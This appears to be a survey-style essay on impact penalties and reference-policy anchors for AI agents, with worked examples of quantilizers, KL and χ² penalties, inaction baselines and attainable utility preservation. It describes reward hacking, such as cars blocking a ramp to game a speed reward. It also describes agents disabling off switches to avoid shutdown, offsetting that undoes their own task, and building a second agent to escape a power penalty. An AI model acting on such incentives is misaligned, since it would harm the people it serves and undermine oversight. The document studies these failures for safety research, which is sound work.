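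Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* make the comparison simple. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, explains the design. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, for example those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the original weights. When q is 1, the agent imitates the person, and as q shrinks toward zero, it comes to pick the best action the person might conceivably take.

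Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the property that makes this safer than choosing the best action outright:

probability that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ probability that the person takes it ÷ q

If a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most one time in 10,000. The expected harm from anything the designer forgot to mention is likewise at most 100 times what it would be if a person acted. But these limits apply only to a single choice. Over ten independent choices with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be for a person, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

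Carey tested quantilizers in three games with misleading written rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling. People demonstrated each game between 380 and 3,835 times. In all three, agents that simply maximized the written reward did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the benefit came from copying people, and selecting their best actions added little.

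Developers of language models use a softer anchor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgments of sample answers and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model contains errors, they maximize

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over the actions the new policy takes, where P is the new policy's probability for the action and Q is the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies match and infinite if the new policy takes an action the reference never takes. The reference is usually the language model before this stage of training.

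Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose one kind of answer earns a mistaken reward of one million, and the reference policy produces it once in a trillion times. If the new policy produces it once in 100,000 times, its average reward rises by 10, while the KL divergence is less than 0.0002. The new policy scores far higher but is no more useful, and the penalty barely registers the change. When errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's real quality, the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. If a policy had given, in 1% of cases, the highest-reward answer that an automated search could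 find, its KL divergence would have been 13.35 and its reward would have risen by about 0.02.

Anchoring an agent to a reference policy can also fail when the world changes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference policy that predicts how trusted people would act. If its training data contain no examples of people in a certain situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to actions they would never take there, and the anchored agent can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple unprecedented event, the agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. When they trained a language model with such an anchor, the resulting behavior was bad but not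 catastrophic.

A starting-state baseline pulls harder as the town moves further from its original condition, which gives the agent more to gain by interfering. By contrast, an anchor to predicted behavior constrains the agent less as the town changes, because predictions are least certain in unfamiliar conditions. Cohen and colleagues would replace the ordinary predictor with one that requests human help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build such a predictor at a practical scale.

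### Anchoring the states an agent visits

A policy can stay close to the reference policy in each action and still lead to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its written reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

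They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, which they call the occupancy measure μ. The agent maximizes

written reward − λ × √χ²(μ_agent ‖ μ_reference)

where χ² is the average, over the agent's own visits, of μ_agent/μ_reference − 1. It punishes visits to rare states much more than KL does. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 1%, and the two divide the rest of their time in the same way. Then χ² is about 0.8 and KL is about 0.14. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, χ² rises to about 100 and KL only to about 0.6. Even after the square root, the χ² penalty has grown elevenfold and the KL penalty fourfold.

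Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the written reward has a correlation r with what the designer really wants, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. They set the penalty weight λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the written reward under that policy, so the weight falls to zero when the correlation is perfect. They prove that if the agent scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty, it is also better by the designer's real standard. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

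Their experiments gave these scores on the true reward, where higher is better. Each is the median of five runs.

| Task | Reference policy | Written reward, no anchor | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
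| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, every agent did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on. In the traffic task, the written reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars raised it by blocking a ramp so that highway traffic could move freely. The KL penalty on actions prevented such failures in all four tasks but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic task and none in the insulin task. The χ² penalty beat the reference policy in all four. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best of several penalty weights for each method. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble picking that weight, though the χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of weights. In a language-model test, where the two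 kinds of comparison are equivalent because each answer is a single step, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81.

The table shows that an agent anchored to present behavior can still do much better than people do now. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the agents with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that an agent trained on the true reward made over the reference policy. In the pandemic task they achieved only about 11%, although these figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from the anchor and how much from the faulty reward. The charge that the anchor resists improvement is strongest for states that the reference policy never reaches. The χ² penalty is infinite there, so the agent can never bring about something entirely new, however good.

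An anchor on states rewards familiar conditions, as the starting-state baseline does, but the designer obtains its reference distribution by running the reference policy in the same world. If the residents would fell 30 trees while that policy made the delivery, a town with 70 trees is among the usual states, and an agent that saved the 30 trees would be penalized for reaching an unusual one. The anchor discourages such interference only while the distribution is up to date. If the designer recorded it years ago, when nobody felled trees, 100 trees would be the usual state, and the agent would once again have a reason to stop the residents.

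## How do penalties on the agent's own changes work?

An own-impact penalty compares the actual world with a *counterfactual*, a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It therefore leaves out the 30 trees that the residents will fell anyway.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that research on side effects uses the predicted world as a baseline to measure impact and constrain behavior, not to judge how well an agent performs.

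### What "doing nothing" means

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. They imagine that the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The designer picks a huge number of variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

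R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is any complete set of values for those variables. If switching on the AI makes no set of values much more or less likely, R is small.

People might behave differently just because they knew the AI was running. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore keep it in a sealed box that hides whether it is on, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions. They also point out that if the activation signal failed, the builders would probably try again, so the world used to represent the AI's absence would soon contain an AI.

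Their formula uses ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but they note that a causal comparison may be better. If thunderstorms were the usual cause of disturbances in the gas, for example, worlds in which the AI stayed off would be stormier than average, and the penalty would count calm weather as the AI's impact.

Later researchers mostly assume that the agent is running and has a no-op available. Let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had acted as it did for the first k steps and then done nothing. The *inaction baseline* is sₜ⁽⁰⁾, in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, in which the agent acted as it did until the last step and then did nothing.

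Suppose the residents cut down 10 trees a day for three days, and the agent's delivery destroys 5 more on the second day. The number of trees standing at the end of each day is as follows, with the deviation from the actual world in brackets.

| | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 100 | 90 | 75 | 65 |
| Starting-state baseline, s₀ | 100 (0) | 100 (10) | 100 (25) | 100 (35) |
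| Inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 80 (5) | 70 (5) |
| Stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | – | 90 (0) | 80 (5) | 65 (0) |

On day 3, the stepwise baseline starts from the 75 trees actually standing the evening before and subtracts the 10 that the residents remove. The 5 trees the agent removed are already missing from that 75, so they no longer add to the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, they count again on every later day, which can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. This problem is called offsetting.

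Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* to avoid penalizing a single action repeatedly and to never penalize doing nothing. They interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline fits a world that was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits a world that other processes would put in order if the agent left them alone. The stepwise baseline fits a world in which those processes keep adjusting to the agent's actions.

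Whoever defines the no-op can influence the size of the penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing an agent's actions somewhat as an insurer prices risks, fixes the no-op in a contract so that the agent's operator can't look at the price and then pick whichever default makes it lowest. Under this contract, an action has a side effect if it changes what is likely to happen to a listed item, such as a financial ledger or a database, compared with the no-op, and the agent can't reverse the change by itself, quickly and cheaply.

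### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the penalty is small. When the vase later falls off the end, the baseline already includes the fall, because it would happen even if the agent did nothing on that step.

Designers close most of this loophole with *inaction rollouts*. After each action, the program uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. It then compares the two predictions. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the program penalizes the agent when it puts the vase on the belt.

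Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, take a weighted average over the whole course instead:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is the value of the state k steps into the rollout. Suppose the value is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. If it breaks after two steps, the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ), or 1 − γ², compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The difference is γ², about 0.98 when γ is 0.99. If the vase takes 100 steps to reach the end of the belt, the difference is only about 0.37. Late effects count for less, but they never drop out entirely.

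Comparing an action with doing nothing for just one step can badly understate the action's effect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the penalty depends only on how long the agent could stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, because an agent that did nothing on that step could still disable the switch on the next. If the comparison is instead with being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 250 at the value of 0.996 they used in their tests.

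Rollouts still fail when the task requires the action that sets off the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If the front door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent as soon as it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would leave the door open. The agent cannot leave without this penalty. Once it is outside, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline still has a closed door and an unbroken vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline for this reason.

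Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next several steps and the program compares that plan with doing nothing for the same period. Closing the door within that period would lower the penalty. The agent would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on.

### Measuring what remains possible

After choosing a baseline, the designer still has to express the difference between the baseline world and the actual one as a number. A measure that counts specific features, such as trees, misses any feature the designer didn't think of. The most studied measures instead compare what the agent could still bring about from each world, so nobody has to list the features that matter.

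The simplest is *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it would be to get from the actual state sₜ to the baseline state s′ₜ:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x, as defined earlier, but s′ₜ can now be any baseline. The measure still penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to fix this, looks at every state the world could be in, not just the baseline:

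d = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. For each state, the program computes how much easier it would have been to reach from the baseline than it is from the actual state, or zero if it would have been no easier. The penalty is the average of these losses.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the formula with a room that contains two vases, which can't be mended once broken. There are four possible states: both vases whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks vase 1 when both would otherwise be whole, it can no longer reach the state with both vases whole or the state with only vase 2 broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2.

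Now add a cat that will knock over vase 2 unless the agent stops it. With γᵣ at 1, so that the number of steps doesn't matter, the measures give these penalties:

| If the agent did nothing | What the agent does | Unreachability | Relative reachability, losses only | Relative reachability, losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases stay whole | Breaks vase 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both vases stay whole | Breaks both | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
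| The cat breaks vase 2 | Saves vase 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The cat breaks vase 2 | Saves vase 2 and breaks vase 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first two rows show that relative reachability responds to the amount of damage. The last row shows why the program compares states one by one. The agent has destroyed a vase that would have survived, but it can reach two states from the actual world and two from the baseline, so a program that only counted its options would find no change. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to penalizing a loss of *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence the future.

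*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal the agent might have had instead of its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. The penalty for an action is

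penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

and the agent's reward at each step becomes

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / (the sum of Qᵢ(s, no-op) over all goals)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. An action that lowers the first to 7 and raises the second to 12 has a penalty of 5. Dividing by 20 gives 0.25, and with λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.17 of reward.

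The division makes λ easier to interpret. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent can't pursue any other goal afterward, so every Qᵢ falls to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. With a task reward of 1, the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. The task reward has to outweigh the penalty because the penalty also covers effects the designer wanted.

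The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean factory floor, and broken equipment interferes with everything the factory could have made with it. Designers often discover a mistake in the reward only after the agent has acted on it. If the agent has kept most goals achievable, the corrected goal is probably among them, even if nobody included it in the auxiliary goals.

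Relative reachability is close to a special case of this method. If the designer supplies one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise, the attainable reward for each goal is the reachability of its state.

None of these measures requires the world to be in a particular state, so an agent can keep possibilities open and still leave the world looking quite different from the baseline. Suppose an agent rearranges the furniture in an office and could put everything back. With γᵣ at 1, neither unreachability nor relative reachability penalizes this change. By contrast, a penalty on each chair's distance from its baseline position would apply at every step until the agent moved the chair back.

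However, reachability measures track which states the agent can reach, and other people may not be able to reach the same ones. If an agent locks the town's tool shed and keeps the key, it can still fetch any tool, so every state remains within its reach, but the residents can no longer get in. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) criticizes reachability measures because they register no change when an assistant gradually reduces a bystander's influence without closing off any states. It proposes measuring the bystander's empowerment directly.

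### Losses only, or any difference

A *one-sided* measure counts only losses, as relative reachability does with max(…, 0). A *two-sided* measure counts any difference, as attainable utility preservation does with the absolute value. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can each be made one-sided or two-sided, and the choice determines whether the agent is penalized for some improvements.

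In the two-vase room, saving vase 2 from the cat brings no penalty under the one-sided version and a penalty of 1/2 under the two-sided version. The versions agree in the first two rows of the table, where only the agent changes the room. In such a world, with γᵣ at 1 and no chance events, an agent can never gain a reachable state, because it could have reached that state from the start. It gains reachable states relative to the baseline only when it prevents a loss that would have happened without it. When γᵣ is below 1, bringing a state closer also counts as a gain, so a two-sided measure penalizes an agent for making useful things easier to do.

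The word "loss" here refers to possibilities, whatever their value, so even a one-sided measure still resists permanent improvements such as eradicating a disease.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, because designers must be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. In that baseline, it can achieve no goals. If it hides in the factory to avoid being switched off, its ability to achieve every goal rises above the baseline. A one-sided measure penalizes only losses, so it gives no penalty here, while a two-sided measure gives a large one. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with the inaction baseline and found that the one-sided versions led agents to disable their off switch. They also point out that penalizing gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that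 people want.

Naiff and Goel report Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can get around a limit on gaining power by building a second agent. The penalty measures only what the first agent can do, so it may miss power that the second one acquires. A limit on losing abilities does not have this weakness, because a second agent does not restore what the first has lost.

Some recent designs have gone back to counting losses. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combine random auxiliary goals and the stepwise baseline with a one-sided penalty:

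penalty = the average, over all goals i, of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))|

Their test comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The penalty discourages the agent from smashing the vat and gives it no reason to save the child, who would be trapped in the baseline too. In one layout, an agent with this penalty rescued the trapped person only 0.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues therefore added a second term, which applies the same Qᵢ to the trapped person's position and rewards actions that improve on the no-op from there. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%. The added term does not penalize impact, and the designer must specify whose situation matters.

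*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes penalizing only harm. The agent maximizes the outcome minus β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer names this action or takes it from a baseline policy. The objective has the same form as one with an impact penalty, but it doesn't penalize improvements, even permanent ones. It suits problems such as choosing between surgery and a milder treatment, where doctors know which outcomes are worse. A designer who wants a general penalty usually doesn't know this.

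### Future tasks and a proof about interference

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turn the penalty into a bonus. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. Besides its task reward, the agent receives

bonus(s) = β × D × the sum, over all future tasks i, of F(i) × γ^Nᵢ(s)

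Each future task is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the probability that people will ask for task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. D is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then. (If Nᵢ(s) is uncertain, the formula uses the expected value of γ^Nᵢ(s).)

By itself, this bonus leads the agent to interfere, for example by taking away a person's meal to keep future tasks involving it possible. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with two states, x₀ and x₁. The world moves from x₀ to x₁ unless the agent prevents it, and it cannot move back. If F(0) and F(1) are how likely people are to want x₀ and x₁, the agent gains by preventing the move whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1). With γ at 0.99, it lets the world move on only if people are at least 100 times as likely to want x₁ as x₀.

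Their remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. In the calculation, the real agent sets out for goal i from the actual state s, and the reference agent sets out from the baseline state s′. The bonus for that task counts only once both have arrived, so γ^Nᵢ(s) becomes

γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

If the person has eaten the meal in the baseline, the reference agent can't complete tasks involving the meal, so those tasks add nothing to the bonus whatever the real agent does. If the vase is whole in the baseline but the real agent has broken it, the real agent can't complete tasks that require an intact vase and loses the bonus for them. In a deterministic environment, the loss on each task is max(0, γ^Nᵢ(s′) − γ^Nᵢ(s)). One-sided relative reachability adds up the same quantity, so the two methods create the same incentives.

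Krakovna and colleagues then prove that this bonus creates no incentive to interfere. Their test sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any policy does better than the baseline policy. At every step and for every task, the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′) is at least Nᵢ(s′), so the agent's bonus is at most γ^Nᵢ(s′). An agent that follows the baseline policy is in state s′ and receives exactly that amount. Therefore, no policy can collect a larger total bonus across all steps and tasks than the baseline policy does.

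The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that the designer has supplied the baseline policy, and that this policy runs from the first step. It also allows ties, so although an agent gains nothing by saving the meal, it may not lose anything either, just as saving vase 2 carried no penalty under the one-sided measure. A two-sided measure would penalize the agent for saving the meal, but it would penalize a welcome rescue in the same way.

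Krakovna and colleagues explain how random events can reward an agent for interfering. Suppose a person walking into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person from knocking it over, and it should not break the vase itself if the person leaves it whole. If the program simulates the actual world and the baseline separately, and the agent does nothing, the probability that the vase is whole in both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, it is certain to stay whole in the actual world, so the probability that it is whole in both rises to 0.9. Guarding the vase therefore increases the bonus for any task that needs it.

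The incentive disappears if the same chance events occur in both worlds. The person then knocks over the vase in both or in neither, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent stands guard. In a simulation, the designer can arrange this by using the same random seed, the number that determines the chance events. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where nobody can rerun the same chance events without the agent.

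### Worlds where nothing else moves

Own-impact penalties and preservation designs coincide when the agent is the only source of change, as in the town without residents, and the baseline notation shows why. Write I(s) for the state that follows s when the agent does nothing. In a static world, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, I(s) = s. Doing nothing for any number of steps then leaves the world at s₀, so the inaction baseline sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the starting state at every step. Whatever the deviation measure,

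d(sₜ; sₜ⁽⁰⁾) = d(sₜ; s₀)

The two penalties are therefore equal for everything the agent could do, so training with either gives the agent the same incentives. A designer who tests an agent alone in a room with a vase can find out whether it spares the vase, but not whether it would restrain a person who came in. One environment that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way, is static in this sense.

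The stepwise baseline differs from the other two even in a static world, because its reference is the state one step ago. If a town has 100 trees and the agent destroys 5 while nobody else fells any, the baseline for its next action is 95 trees, not 100.

A recent design relies on a static baseline. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent meant to be *corrigible*, which means that it lets people correct it or switch it off. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing its task. The fourth adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in:

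penalty = the average, over all auxiliary goals i, of |expected uᵢ before − expected uᵢ after|

where uᵢ is how well a state scores on goal i. One such goal could be that the off switch still works.

In the single-step version of the model, Nayebi defines the no-op as an action that leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the present state. The penalty compares this baseline with the state after both the agent's move and the person's reply, so it cannot separate what the agent changed from what the person changed. It also counts an improvement on any auxiliary goal against the agent as much as a loss.

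The strict order also removes the tradeoff that β allows. An agent with an ordinary impact penalty breaks the eggs if the omelette is valuable enough. In Nayebi's single-step model, the best policy pursues the task only as far as it can while keeping the impact penalty at zero, so it would leave the eggs alone if breaking them affected any auxiliary goal.

In Nayebi's multi-step version, the world can change between moves, and doing nothing (the no-op) is one of the agent's ordinary actions. One of its conditions is that no move may raise the expected loss of human control above its level under the no-op. This limits only increases in the loss, so the agent may leave people with more control than they would have had if it had done nothing.

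## When does comparison with doing nothing pull the world back?

An inaction baseline includes everything that people and natural processes would have done without the agent, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. It leaves out everything the agent has done, including its task. Once the agent finishes, the world differs from the baseline by at least the result of the task, and the penalty applies for as long as that difference lasts. If the agent already has its reward, it can raise its score by destroying the result.

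### Ten trees that would have died

Suppose a disease will kill 10 of the town's 100 trees this year unless the agent treats them, and nobody plans to fell any. Treating the trees earns the agent a one-time reward of 50. At the end of each of the next eight years, the agent loses 1 for each tree of difference between the number standing and the baseline.

Under the inaction baseline, the target is 90 trees in each of those years. If the agent treats the 10 trees and leaves them standing, the count is 10 too high, and the agent receives a penalty of 10 a year. Its score is 50 − 80 = −30, so it would do better to let the trees die and score 0. It would do better still to treat the trees, collect the reward, take the first year's penalty and then fell all 10. The count would match the baseline from then on, and the agent would score 50 − 10 = 40.

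| What the agent does | Score, starting-state baseline | Score, inaction baseline | Score, stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats the trees and leaves them | 50 | −30 | 40 |
| Treats the trees and fells them after a year | −20 | 40 | 30 |

A larger reward doesn't help, because the agent keeps it whether or not it fells the trees. If the treatment earned 500, leaving the trees would score 420 and felling them 490. A lower weight β shrinks the gap from 70 to 70β but never reverses it, so the agent spares the trees only if felling them reduces its reward by more than 70β. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same incentive in an agent that rescues a vase, collects the reward and then disposes of the vase, because the penalty continues while the vase is unbroken. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behavior in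 a small test with a vase on a conveyor belt.

A one-sided measure counts only losses, so the agent would receive no penalty for the surviving trees. But some tasks require a loss. If the residents ask the agent to clear 10 trees for a playground, it would be penalized every year for the missing trees even under a one-sided measure, and it could reduce the penalty by planting new ones on the finished playground.

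An agent may also have changed the world before anyone penalized its impact. Naiff and Goel point out that the inaction baseline then gives it a reason to undo its earlier actions as far as it can, even if that causes harm. If someone restarts the agent just after it has treated the trees, its new baseline has 100 living trees and it leaves them alone. Without the restart, it fells 10 of them. The residents want the same thing in both cases, so the objection that the baseline's date is arbitrary applies here too.

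### A pull toward a world that never existed

The town had 100 trees when the agent started, still has 100 after the treatment, and has never had 90. The starting-state baseline therefore gives the best score to treating the trees and leaving them, as the table shows. The inaction baseline favors the course of events that the treatment prevented, because it preserves the default trajectory rather than the present state.

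In a well-known thought experiment, an AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, compared with a baseline in which it does nothing. Suppose about 60 million people a year would die without the cure and 50 million with it. If the impact measure tracks the number of deaths, the agent can return to the baseline by killing 10 million other people a year. If it tracks which individuals die, the agent would have to kill the patients it cured. The agent might also hide the cure, because patients' relief and hospitals' lost income are departures from the baseline too. The measure therefore gives it a reason to keep other people behaving as they would have if it had done nothing.

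Now suppose that doctors elsewhere are about to eliminate malaria. The inaction baseline already includes the lives they will save, so the agent has no reason to resist the fall in deaths from malaria. It cancels only the fall in deaths that it caused itself. Under a starting-state baseline, it would have a reason to cancel both falls.

The agent in this story undoes the improvement that people asked for. That is worse than the reluctance to improve things that any penalty on change creates, since a merely reluctant agent would have left the patients as they were. This behavior is also hard to catch with Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, and an agent with no reward for curing cancer has no cure to offset.

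### What the stepwise baseline gives up

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 in the first year, because doing nothing would have let the trees die. From then on, the living trees are part of the baseline. Felling them would depart from that baseline and add another penalty of 10, so the agent leaves them standing and scores 40.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo a change later, but an agent can still build the reversal into its original action. For example, it could cure a patient's cancer with a treatment that kills the patient on the day the cancer would have. Lindner and colleagues' claim that the baseline removes every incentive to offset is therefore too broad. Suppose the program predicts the eight years after each action and penalizes the average deviation. A lasting treatment leaves 10 extra trees in every year, for a penalty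 of 10. A treatment that wears off after one year leaves 10 extra trees in only that year, for a penalty of 1.25. The agent then scores 40 with the lasting treatment and 48.75 with the one that wears off.

The stepwise baseline also discourages reversals that people would want. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, one such reversal is closing the front door before the wind knocks over the vase. Suppose reaching the store is worth 10, the broken vase is worth −4, the delay from closing the door is worth −1, and nothing else counts.

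With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent loses 4 as soon as it opens the door. Leaving the door open then scores 10 − 4 = 6. Closing it doesn't recover the 4, and the score falls to 5. A two-sided measure lowers that to 1, because the broken vase is now the default and saving it counts as another deviation of 4. Under the inaction baseline, leaving the door open still scores 6, but closing it avoids the penalty for the vase and scores 9.

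Suppose a self-driving car earns its reward at the far end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to get there, and afterward it keeps rolling if it does nothing. Farther along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout penalizes the car for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian by default, so braking gains it nothing, and a two-sided measure penalizes it for braking. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the car stayed parked and the pedestrian is unharmed, which gives the car a reason to stop.

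Felling the saved trees and braking at the light both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. The agent has a reason to do both if the baseline leaves out its earlier action, but no reason to do either if the baseline includes it. A designer who changes only the baseline's starting point therefore cannot penalize delayed effects without also giving the agent an incentive to offset the effects of its earlier actions.

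The starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff in the examples with the trees and the door, because a successful agent leaves the trees alive and the vase whole, as they were at the start. It would not help when the agent's task is to plant trees, because the agent could lower its penalty by digging them up again. It also still leads an agent to restrain the residents.

There is a good argument for penalizing the agent when it opens the door, because someone may switch it off while it is outside, and the vase will then break. Inaction rollouts favor plans that are safe to abandon halfway. For example, an agent building a nuclear plant would have a reason to install the safety systems before the reactor can run. But if it has already built the reactor, the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to add the safety systems afterward, because by then a release of radiation is the default outcome.

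These rollouts can also misjudge actions that are safe only as part of a sequence. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, and the rollout predicts what happens if it does nothing in midair, not even prepare to land. They suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next. An agent that planned to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it. However, if it reconsidered its plan once outside, it would still save time by walking away, because the baseline prediction from there already includes the vase breaking.

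### An agent that ties its own hands

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to stop its later self from having certain options. The stepwise baseline can cause this inconsistency when combined with attainable utility preservation, which measures impact by how well the agent could pursue other goals.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to reach a tool shed, and γ is 0.9. A delivery robot starts 10 steps from the shed, passes within one step of it and ends 10 steps away on the other side. When the robot is n steps away, the goal is worth 0.9ⁿ if it steps toward the shed and 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ if it waits for a step. The penalty for stepping toward the shed is the difference between these two values, and each step away from the shed is penalized in the same way, by comparison with waiting. Before weighting, the penalties add up to about 0.50 as the robot approaches the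 shed and another 0.50 as it moves away.

The robot could instead throw away the key to the shed before setting out. This makes the goal unattainable and incurs a penalty of about 0.31, but the rest of the walk then adds no penalty. The robot ends up about 0.68 better off by locking itself out of a shed it never intended to enter, and it would give up almost that much reward for the chance to do so. Its measured impact falls by two-thirds, although its delivery affects the town exactly as before and the residents may have wanted the key.

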